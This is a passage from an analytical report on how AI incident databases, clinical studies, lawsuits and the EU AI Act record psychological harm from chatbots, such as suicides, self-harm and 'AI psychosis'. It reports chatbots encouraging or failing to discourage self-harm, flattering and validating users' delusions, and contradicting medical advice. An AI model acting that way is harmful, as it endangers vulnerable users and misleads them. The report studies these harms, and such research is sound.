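The newer AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) rates the severity of harm in each AIID incident using MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten are based on CSET's taxonomy, and MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model reads the reports and assigns the ratings. MIT reports that the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other.

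Classifying incidents with a model has one advantage over the old compensation lists. Claims for repetitive strain injury could only begin once the condition had a name, so the first years of figures were almost impossible to interpret. MIT's model can apply a new category to old incidents as easily as to new ones, so a jump in recorded psychological harm from one year to the next need not come from the category's introduction. It could still come from journalists taking more interest in the subject.

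The scale has two weaknesses for psychological harm. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so an article that never mentions the victim's state of mind will lead to the same rating as one whose victim was briefly upset. MIT also says that because the scale rates incidents one at a time, it does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. Adding psychological harm to the list of categories helps with cases already in the database, but does not bring in cases that have no single event.

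### The study of child-related incidents

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much psychological harm the databases contain when researchers look for it. The researchers gathered 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or could credibly have done so: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. They excluded speculation without an observed event, duplicates, and reports with too little detail to code.

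Two team members coded each incident independently and settled their differences by discussion. They gave each incident one "internal" harm, to the child or a small group; one "external" harm, to an institution or the wider population; and one failure mode, the problem most directly involved. The team measured reliability by comparing the coders' first answers for 150 incidents using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. By convention, values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions, and the researchers treat their findings about failure modes as provisional.

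The press reports did not support any internal harm code for 112 incidents. The other 1,219 divide as follows.

| Internal harm | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Representation, dignity and social identity | 475 | 39% |
| Psychological | 409 | 34% |
| Autonomy | 135 | 11% |
| Physical and health | 85 | 7% |
| Privacy and information security | 75 | 6% |
| All others | 40 | 3% |

Sexualised images and sexual exploitation of children account for 447 of the 475 incidents in the first row. In one case, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. The girls had never used the app, so no check on its users' age or mental state would have protected them. The largest groups within psychological harm are compulsive use (79 incidents), self-harm (69) and deteriorating health (66).

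The researchers attributed 196 incidents mainly to a fault in the model, such as an unreliable or invented answer. They attributed 779 to how people or organisations had deployed the system, including chatbots that discussed adult topics with children and companies that broke the rules. Misuse accounted for most of the rest. They concluded that testing a model before release cannot anticipate most of the reported harm to children. That seems right for the reported cases, even if some of the coding is doubtful, because the gap between the two counts is so large.

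The reported cases may not be representative of the real ones. Jiao and colleagues say that slow-accumulating harms, such as dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic trouble regulating emotions, "rarely produce a discrete reportable event" and are probably undercounted. They warn against concluding from the reported cases that sexualised images do more harm than dependency. They also note that every account came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a company, and never directly from a child.

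The supply of news stories is probably a bigger obstacle to recording slow harm than definitions are. The OECD monitor, whose definition covers circumstances as well as events, provided 86% of the incidents in the sample, so the sample should have few gaps for slow harm if definitions were the main obstacle. Compulsive use did get into the data, but probably because somebody had already turned many private experiences into something a newspaper could report, such as a lawsuit or a campaign group's investigation.

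Undercounting cumulative harm can also distort findings that seem unrelated to it. Li and colleagues studied 499 generative AI incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC. They excluded the OECD monitor because its entries get no manual review and its definition is broader. Most of the incidents harmed people who were not using the system, such as the targets of deepfakes. The researchers inferred that users get the benefits of generative AI while other people bear most of the harm. But they acknowledge that addiction, isolation and the loss of critical thinking may fall largely on users, and that such harms are unlikely to appear in databases of single events. The finding may fairly describe what the press reports, but it is weak evidence about who is worse off overall.

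### One death under five sets of rules

The coding rules can hide psychological harm even when a case reaches a database. Jiao and colleagues discuss a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide in 2024 after several months in a close relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. They coded the internal harm as loss of life, in the physical and health category, and the external harm as damage to public health. They explain that they coded the reported outcome and used the failure mode, "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design", to capture the psychological path that led to it.

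So the boy's death is not among the 409 psychological incidents. It is in the same category as a robotaxi's failure to stop for a school bus and a robot knocking over a child in a shopping centre. The researchers seem somewhat uneasy about this, since elsewhere in the paper they cite the same death as a representative case of psychological harm.

Because self-harm is a psychological code and death is a physical one, the rule can make the psychological count fall as a chatbot becomes more dangerous. Suppose that each year reporters find 100 teenagers who became dependent on a chatbot. In the first year, 85 withdraw from school and friends, 10 harm themselves and 5 die. In the second, the figures are 65, 15 and 20. The psychological count falls from 95 to 80, so a reader who looked only at that category would think things were improving.

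Readers can recover some of the lost information from the failure mode, but only if they combine the two codes. Overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design was the main failure in 146 incidents, and only 49 of these had a psychological internal harm. Some of the other 97 probably involved someone trusting a wrong answer without psychological harm. The published totals do not show how many resembled the Character.AI case.

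The same death would look different under other rules.

| Scheme | Harm codes for each incident | Category for psychological harm? | Where the death could appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, first edition | Several | Yes | Physical and psychological |
| CSET, second edition | Several | No | Physical |
| MIT | A rating in each of 13 categories | Yes | Physical and psychological |
| Li and colleagues | Up to two | Yes | Both, if coders judged them the two most severe |
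| Jiao and colleagues | One internal, one external | Yes | Physical |

If each incident gets a single code, the totals add up because no incident is counted twice, and coders do not have to decide how many minor harms to include. A single code can still show how the harm came about. Japan's labour ministry also puts each claim in one category, and it counts suicides among the mental illness claims because the illness links the death to work.

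### The case for a narrow unit

The AIID's editors know that using the single incident as their unit excludes a good deal, but they have reasons for keeping it. A reader can open any record, see what happened, to whom and roughly when, and check it against the sources, which isn't possible with a trend. The records also share a structure, because editors can ask the same five questions of a car crash and a false arrest. McGregor modelled the database on those used in aviation, where investigators study one failure at a time to prevent the next. An engineer can do more with an account of one misread stop sign than with a general finding that driving software makes mistakes.

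Recording every case could also be unmanageable. Paeth and colleagues note that even a small rate of invented answers in a popular chatbot can affect thousands of people, and McGregor warns that the number of possible misuse records is approaching infinity. Atherton and McGregor seek a middle course, since counting only grave injuries would miss most of what goes wrong, while counting every annoyance would make serious cases hard to find among complaints about outages.

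The argument is strong on verification but weaker on comparability, because one record can cover thousands of Dutch families and another a single bad court filing. Two years with the same number of incidents may have involved very different amounts of harm. The need for a checkable event also does not justify leaving out psychological harm or allowing only one code per incident, because both are decisions about how to describe a case after an editor has accepted it.

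The editors keep much of what they reject and record it as "issues". But the AIID defines an issue as an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". A sound study showing that a system has already harmed people across a large population, without identifying any of them, would count as an issue, and so presumably would a company's estimate of how many of its users show signs of suicidal intent. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues planned to align issues with the OECD's "hazards", a term that also refers to harm that has not happened yet.

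## Chatbots and suicidal users: incident counts against estimated totals

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users were in more than one group.

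These counts cover people in distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Some of them would have been suicidal without it, and it may have helped others. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), including the AIID's director, McGregor, estimated how often chatbots respond badly to such users and whether this is becoming more common. They argue that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report harm, how much they use a system and how likely each use is to do harm. A count can double because newspapers take an interest, or because twice as many people use the system.

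### The question format

The researchers write each question in a format called SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event, timeframe). The table shows their question about chatbots and self-harm.

| Part | What it fixes | In the chatbot question |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and conversational AI systems |
| Opportunity | What exposes the subject to harm | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
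| Risk event | The harm to count | The system encourages, or fails to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Timeframe | The period | A calendar year, with 2024 compared to 2025 |

The study therefore counts poor responses, not injuries. A person can come to no harm after a poor response or die after many good ones. The format would also work for a question about injury, such as how many American teenagers who use a companion chatbot every week need hospital treatment for self-harm each year, but nobody seems to publish the figures needed to answer it.

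For each year, the researchers estimate harm (the number of risk events) and exposure (the number of opportunities for one), then divide harm by exposure to get a rate. They call a trend "mitigating" if exposure rises while the rate falls, and "escalating" if both rise. They did not classify the trends in AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams because they could not determine a direction from the data.

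### What the databases contain

The researchers had a language model check which of the AIID's records matched the question. It found two full matches for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 concerned individuals who had died, harmed themselves or become suicidal. Three were reports of safety tests in which chatbots gave testers bad answers, and three were composite stories about many people. One composite came from OpenAI's statement about suicidal users. The AIID's editors accepted that composite as an incident, though their default rules would probably make it an issue. The model also estimated how many harmful events each record represented. Its total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all of it from two of the composites.

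The OECD monitor had eight full matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Duplicates are common because the monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window. If a newspaper covers a death again months later, when the family sues, the monitor may record it as a new incident.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
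|---|---|---|
| AIID, full matches | 2 | 12 |
| AIID, individual people only | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor, full matches | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, without duplicates and composites | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated US conversations with a poor response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The rise in the database counts is weak evidence of a trend. The researchers' rule is to abstain when either year has fewer than three full matches, and the AIID had two for 2024. They use the counts only as a minimum and as a loose check on the direction of their main estimate.

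The 12 records and the estimate of 4 million conversations measure different things, so dividing one by the other does not give the undercount. Six of the records concern individual people who died, harmed themselves or became suicidal, and the other six are safety tests and composite stories. The estimate includes every poor response, regardless of its consequences. Nobody knows how many of the 4 million conversations preceded an injury.

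Injuries must be undercounted too, by an unknown amount. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, make a record that survives and pass that record on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. If half of the cases that reached each filter got through it, one in 64 would reach the database.

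### Rebuilding the 2.4 million and the 4 million

The calculation starts from the number of American chatbot users. About 140 million people a week used ChatGPT in January 2024, and about 18% of its users are American, which gives 25 million. ChatGPT received roughly three-quarters of web traffic to the main chatbots, so the estimate for all chatbots is about 34 million. The same method gives 243 million for December 2025.

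They then assume that 0.15% of these users have a relevant conversation each week, the share OpenAI found for ChatGPT. For January 2024, that gives about 51,000 conversations a week, or 220,000 over the month.

Finally, they estimate the share of these conversations in which the chatbot responds poorly. They infer from OpenAI's published test results that it was 60% up to July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update to the model. The table recalculates the totals from these inputs, assuming that the number of users grew linearly between the known figures. Its totals differ slightly from the published ones.

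| Period | Average US weekly users | Relevant conversations | Assumed share of poor responses | Poor responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 53 million | 4.1 million | 60% | 2.5 million |
| January–July 2025 | 121 million | 5.5 million | 60% | 3.3 million |
| August–September 2025 | 190 million | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 228 million | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
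| All of 2025 | 159 million | 12.4 million | 33% | 4.2 million |

The number of relevant conversations tripled, but the share of them with poor responses fell from about 60% to 33%, so the number of poor responses rose by about two-thirds. The researchers therefore class the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence. Their simulation allows each harm estimate to be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. It gives a weight of 58.6% to mitigating, 9.8% to escalating and 31.6% to no classification.

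On the same assumptions, poor responses peaked at roughly 650,000 in July 2025 and fell to about 130,000 by December, a reversal that the annual totals do not show. The December figure is close to that of January 2024, when chatbots had a seventh as many American users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a spike and a fall within a single period.

### How much the estimate depends on OpenAI

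This estimate relies mostly on one company's figures from one period, and its weakest part is the shares of poor responses. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to draw bad answers, and warned that its error rates were "not representative of average production traffic". The researchers applied those rates to ordinary conversations, so the true share in 2024 was probably well below 60%. If it was 6%, and the later shares were also ten times too high, the totals would be about 240,000 and 400,000. OpenAI also counts as poor any answer that does not fully comply with its guidelines, and some of those answers may neither encourage self-harm nor fail to discourage it.

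The fall in the rate is better supported, although its size depends on the test. OpenAI estimated that its updates cut the rate of non-compliant responses about suicide and self-harm by 65% in actual use, close to the 60% fall the researchers found, from 20% to 8%. But over the whole period, the researchers' rate fell by 87%, from 60% to 8%. When clinicians compared answers to difficult self-harm conversations, they found only 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from its predecessor GPT-4o. If the share of poor responses had fallen by 52% from August 2025, there would have been about 5.3 million of them that year, a rate of 43%. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable only 71–77% of the time.

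The 0.15% affects both totals but cancels out of the rate, so it matters less than it seems to. It is an October 2025 figure for ChatGPT's users worldwide, but the researchers apply it to Americans on every chatbot, including for January 2024. By May 2026 Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. If people were half as likely to bring suicidal thoughts to a chatbot in 2024 as in 2025, the number of poor responses more than tripled between the two years.

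Rare events are also hard to detect accurately. Suppose 1,000 of every million users have a conversation about suicidal plans, and a detector catches 900 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. It would flag about 1,900 people, more than half of them mistakenly. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives, but the post gives no error rates for its detector.

It is also hard to believe that 243 million Americans used a chatbot every week in December 2025, since Mengesha and colleagues, in a separate case study, put the number of American adults who use the internet at 249 million. Their method counts a person twice if they use two chatbots, and web traffic is a rough guide to the number of people. The total of 12 million relevant conversations also doesn't show how many people were involved. It could come from 12 million people in one week each, or from about 230,000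 people in every week of the year.

The researchers had better data on driverless vehicle crashes, which could be counted because the American road safety regulator requires companies to report them, although the miles driven were still an estimate. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 crashes per million miles. The simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

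Counting poor responses avoids relying on news reports, but it still treats harm as a series of separate events. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article in a medical journal, argues that risk in chatbot use develops over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point. Lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people can all happen without the chatbot writing anything overtly unsafe. If someone stayed up until four every morning talking to a chatbot that was always polite and careful, those conversations would not add to the 4 million.

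### Patients' records

Evidence about injury comes mostly from psychiatrists. The largest study, published in JAMA Psychiatry in October 2026, covers 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Clinicians there had noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). They searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related words and read the 73 cases that involved a psychosis diagnosis. They judged that chatbot use had made psychotic symptoms worse in 28 patients, or 0.013% of all patients in the study.

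According to a Korean article on the study, Lee's *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (2026), the chatbot appeared to amplify distorted ideas the patient already had in 18 of the 28 cases, and to set off symptoms in three patients who previously had none. A scheme that compensated only new illness would exclude the 18. Japan's test for strokes, which is whether work made a disease clearly worse than its natural course, would at least allow such cases to be considered.

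Seventeen of the 28 were having their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of 17 patients who used chatbots for everyday purposes. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports the suggestion that people in a first episode may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot that validates distorted beliefs. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the groups are small, and clinicians may ask new patients more about recent habits than they ask patients they have treated for years.

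An earlier Danish study searched the notes of about 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. It found 38 patients whose notes were compatible with harm from chatbots, including 11 with delusions and six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another 32 seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example for company or to learn about their illness. The OECD monitor counts the 38 patients as one incident, because it has a single entry for the whole study, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026).

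The share of patients with delusions in the Danish study was about 0.02%, not far from Vanderbilt's 0.013%. Both are probably too low. Danish notes mentioned chatbots for only 126 patients, about 0.2%. By contrast, 48.7% of American adults with mental health conditions said they had used language models for psychiatric support in the past year, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Chatbot Risks Take Center Stage at Psych Congress Elevate*. The countries and years differ, but the gap is so wide that most chatbot use must go unrecorded. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the Danish work, thinks the recorded cases are only a small part of the total (Aarhus University's *New research*).

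A patient may also hide the conversations. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American and former public health policy analyst, told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her therapist, parents and best friend. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents attributed her sleeplessness and anxiety to her job search. A search of her therapist's notes would presumably have found no mention of the conversations.

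### Case reports

Individual reports are more detailed and usually describe more than one possible cause. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. In her chat log, the chatbot told her she was not crazy. She had also been sleeping badly and taking prescription stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had brought on the episode.

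*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl admitted to a London hospital with delusions of grandeur, hallucinations and total insomnia. Her parents had found thousands of messages, going back three months, in which a chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a cold and a low fever, and her doctors investigated physical causes at length. In another case, a 19-year-old man already had psychosis and began spending most of his evenings with a chatbot only after his treatment had begun to disappoint (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, 2026).

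These patients are more like Nellie Kershaw, the asbestos spinner who also had tuberculosis, than the Glasgow worker whose doctors could rule out other causes. But chat logs are a better record of exposure than anything asbestos doctors had, because they are dated and show the exact words the patient received. Britain's Industrial Injuries Advisory Council objected to listing stress mainly because nobody could verify the exposure afterwards, and that objection would usually not apply to a chatbot.

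Reviews of the cases make little use of this. For example, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists one set of patients whose exposure was "not systematically quantified", although the entry for them mentions repeated, prolonged and immersive use.

### Studies of heavy users

Larger studies measure symptoms rather than diagnoses. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people, of whom 10.3% used generative AI every day. These daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression than the other respondents. If that is treated as a relative risk of 1.3, then by the council's arithmetic daily use would account for at most about a quarter of the depression among daily users, well short of the council's test. The survey asked everyone only once, so it cannot show whether the depression or the daily use came first.

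*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a large longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI, partly because people used it to escape or for company. This suggests that the depression often comes first, so a simple comparison of heavy and light users will exaggerate the harm from chatbots. Chatbots may still do harm, since a depressed teenager can become dependent on one and then get worse.

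The same review cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That is about 500 people, compared with the AIID's 12 matches for a year. Nobody checked the answers against chat logs, and teenagers may differ in what they regard as encouragement. But even if nine in ten of those 500 were mistaken or joking, about 50 would still have received such encouragement.

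The amount of use seems to matter. The survey of adults cites an analysis by Phang and colleagues of more than 3 million conversations, in which some people with prolonged daily use showed signs of dependence and reduced social contact, while briefer use was associated with better well-being. Merewether found a similar gradient among asbestos workers, but people choose how long they talk to a chatbot, and those who are already lonely may talk for longer.

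Experiments can avoid that problem by testing the chatbot's behaviour directly. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite research that found leading models validated users 50% more than humans did, including in potentially harmful situations. They propose a cycle in which a vulnerable person confides in a chatbot, the chatbot agrees and invents support for their beliefs, and the person becomes more convinced and more isolated. The research makes this cycle plausible but cannot show how often it makes people ill.

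### "AI psychosis" as a diagnosis

Journalists and some clinicians call these cases "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, typically involving delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations. Olisaeloka and colleagues use the term but call it provisional and say it does not match any existing diagnosis. Reports describe delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thinking, so "psychosis" may be too broad. Olisaeloka and colleagues also think it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads people to use chatbots heavily, and that the heavy use then makes them worse.

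*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, goes further and concludes that present evidence can suggest ways chatbots might cause or worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do. Newspapers are less careful. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* on a paper that links extensive use to dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm, but also to short-term relief from loneliness. The headline says that chatbots appear to be causing serious psychological harm, but the paper drew on existing research and argued for a link.

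At a workshop in Birmingham in March 2026, the philosopher Elisabetta Lalumera asked whether doctors should adopt the concept of "AI psychosis", which she treated as a separate question from whether the phenomenon is real (Imperfect Cognitions' *What is AI psychosis?* (2026)). Hadler's objection to the name "repetition strain injury" applies here too, because "AI psychosis" assumes both an illness and a cause. Like telegraphists' cramp, it would also be a disease that only users of a particular technology could have.

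The term does have practical advantages. A name that includes the cause prompts doctors to ask about it and gives researchers something to search for, and a definition that included the cause helped get PTSD onto compensation lists. But doctors can already diagnose a delusional patient and record how much the patient used a chatbot and who first considered the delusions important. Recording the diagnosis and the chatbot use separately would let researchers test the link between them, whereas combining them in one diagnosis means assuming that link.

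### Lawsuits and the companies' replies

Families have brought several of the best-known cases to court. Adam Raine, a Californian student, died by suicide in April 2025 at 16, and his family sued OpenAI. An Ontario man with no previous psychiatric diagnosis is also suing OpenAI. He opened ChatGPT for help with his son's homework and spent three weeks convinced that he had discovered a groundbreaking mathematical formula. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. Lawsuits can make private chat logs public, but a settlement doesn't establish whether a chatbot caused the harm.

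Several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of its users, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). In October, eight state attorneys general sued the company, alleging among other things that its chatbot had encouraged delusions and had assisted or failed to discourage suicide, Tech Policy Press reported that month. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

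The companies have also changed their products. Character.AI stopped teenagers from holding open-ended conversations with its characters (ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*). In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that its filters had let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less severe than it was, and said it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations. It has since planned a feature that alerts a contact chosen by the user (OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work*).

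In May 2026 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, performance improved by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. These changes came after the period that Mengesha and colleagues studied, so their 33% figure no longer describes ChatGPT. The changes also support part of the families' complaint, because OpenAI would not need such notes if a safeguard that judges one message at a time were enough.

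### The research conference of October 2026

More than 75 academics from 45 universities were due to attend the first conference of the AI Psychological Research Coalition, at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October 2026. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that the organisers put them in working groups with campaigners, policy specialists, journalists and funders. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who helped organise the meeting, had surveyed more than 2,000 middle school pupils in one state. More than half used chatbots, and two to four in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child.

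Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that partnered in the event, told the meeting that "we are in a public health emergency". Existing studies cannot confirm or refute that. They show that very large numbers of distressed people use chatbots, that chatbots sometimes respond badly, and that a few patients have got worse in ways their doctors connect with a chatbot. It is unknown where the scale of harm falls between the 28 patients at Vanderbilt and the 1.2 million people a week at OpenAI.

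### Comparison with the evidence for occupational disease

The table sets the evidence on chatbots beside the kinds that helped diseases onto compensation lists.

| Kind of evidence | Example from occupational disease | Chatbots, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Case reports | Asbestos workers with scarred lungs | Yes, though many patients had other possible causes |
| Series of patients | Wagner's 33 people with mesothelioma | Yes, at Vanderbilt and in Denmark |
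| More exposure, more illness | Merewether's asbestos workers | Partly, for symptoms and dependence but not for diagnosed illness |
| Illness in exposed people compared with others over time | Doll's textile workers | A few studies of symptoms, none large enough for psychosis or suicide |
| Official register of cases | Britain's mesothelioma register | No |
| Detailed record of exposure | Japanese time sheets | Yes, but the companies hold it |

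Mesothelioma is rare without asbestos, but psychosis, depression and suicide were common before chatbots existed, so 28 patients or even 2,800 could not show whether chatbots were the cause. On this evidence the British council would have no grounds for listing any of the three. An incident database can still record a case in which a doctor thinks a chatbot contributed, because doing so doesn't require knowing how often this happens.

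The missing study would have to be large. Suppose 25 of every 100,000 light users of chatbots develop psychosis each year. If heavy users had twice the risk, a group of 10,000 would have five new cases a year instead of two or three, a difference that could easily be chance. A group of 200,000 would have about 100 instead of 50, which chance could not plausibly explain. Researchers would also have to compare people with similar mental health at the start, since depression can lead to heavy use. Shah and Morrin call for population studies, and *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a commentary from November 2026, calls for independent research that follows users over time.

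Denmark's hospital registers could supply the diagnoses, as they did for the studies of teachers and nurses, but they don't record chatbot use. OpenAI could identify heavy users from its logs, but it does not have their medical records. Until someone links the registers to the logs with the users' consent, researchers will have to rely on what patients remember and what doctors happen to write down.

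## What AI reporting laws require companies to report

Chatbot companies have the best record of what their users were exposed to. Editors of an incident database can only ask for it, but a legislature can require companies to report what they know. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that make AI companies report certain harms. The laws differ a good deal in what they cover, but none would reliably produce a report of psychological harm that develops slowly.

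### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, regulates others as high-risk, and places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, to report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where the incident happened.

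A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list of harms resembles the OECD's, but the Act does not include the OECD's "circumstance or series of events".

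artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out the deadlines. A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely, and at most 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death. It is two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests in several countries. If the facts are unclear, the provider can send an incomplete report first.

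The deadline for reporting a harm runs from the day the company becomes aware of it, so a harm can take years to develop without the company being late. This suits slow harms better than the British accident rules, under which Mr Faulds had to give the date of an event. But a company that never becomes aware of a harm has no deadline for reporting it.

### The Commission's draft guidance

The Act told the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

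The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* counts "serious psychological disease" as serious harm to health. A disease is serious if it keeps a person from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. Unlike France's 25% threshold, this test does not require the harm to be permanent. The word "disease" probably excludes distress and undiagnosed dependence.

The draft also accepts indirect causes. If software misreads a scan and the doctor who relies on it gives the wrong treatment, the provider has to report the harm. The test is whether the harm "in its concrete form" would have happened, or probably would have, without the incident. The phrase "concrete form" should help include people whose illness a system hastened or worsened, whom Greenland and Robins said case counts can miss.

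The word "probably" raises the same problem the British council faced, however. If heavy users of a product had a higher risk of depression, but well under double, the company could argue that its product probably did not cause any particular case, and report nothing. Article 73 requires only a "reasonable likelihood" of a link, which a regulator might read as a lower standard.

The draft also covers only intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which matters for psychological harm. This limit should not exclude people who tell a general chatbot about suicidal thoughts, since OpenAI has published an estimate of how many do, which suggests that such use is foreseeable.

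The larger obstacle is the word "incident", which the Act does not define. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and its examples are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. A system that makes people ill by working as its designers intended does not fit that description well. The word "accident" caused a similar difficulty for the British slate worker with silicosis.

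Under the draft, infringements of fundamental rights are reportable only if they significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale, even though the Act does not apply the word "serious" to this outcome. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) interprets this threshold as excluding one-off or minor violations. One seriously ill person is enough for a health report, while a rights report needs many victims. The large-scale threshold suits some diffuse harms. For example, the draft includes a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender, which is reportable without anyone having to find a particular woman it rejected.

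### Duties that have been postponed

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, and according to Data Protection Report (2026), national authorities gained their enforcement powers the same day. But the article has, in effect, no systems to apply to yet, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

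The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. Together, these problems had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market by those dates only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that sold worker-monitoring software in 2026 could keep selling the same version to private employers without ever having to report an incident.

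### The duty on makers of the most capable models

Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models already have a reporting duty. Article 55 requires them to track, document and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", but sets no number of days. The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

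The safety chapter, in the version from the European Commission (2025), sets these deadlines.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
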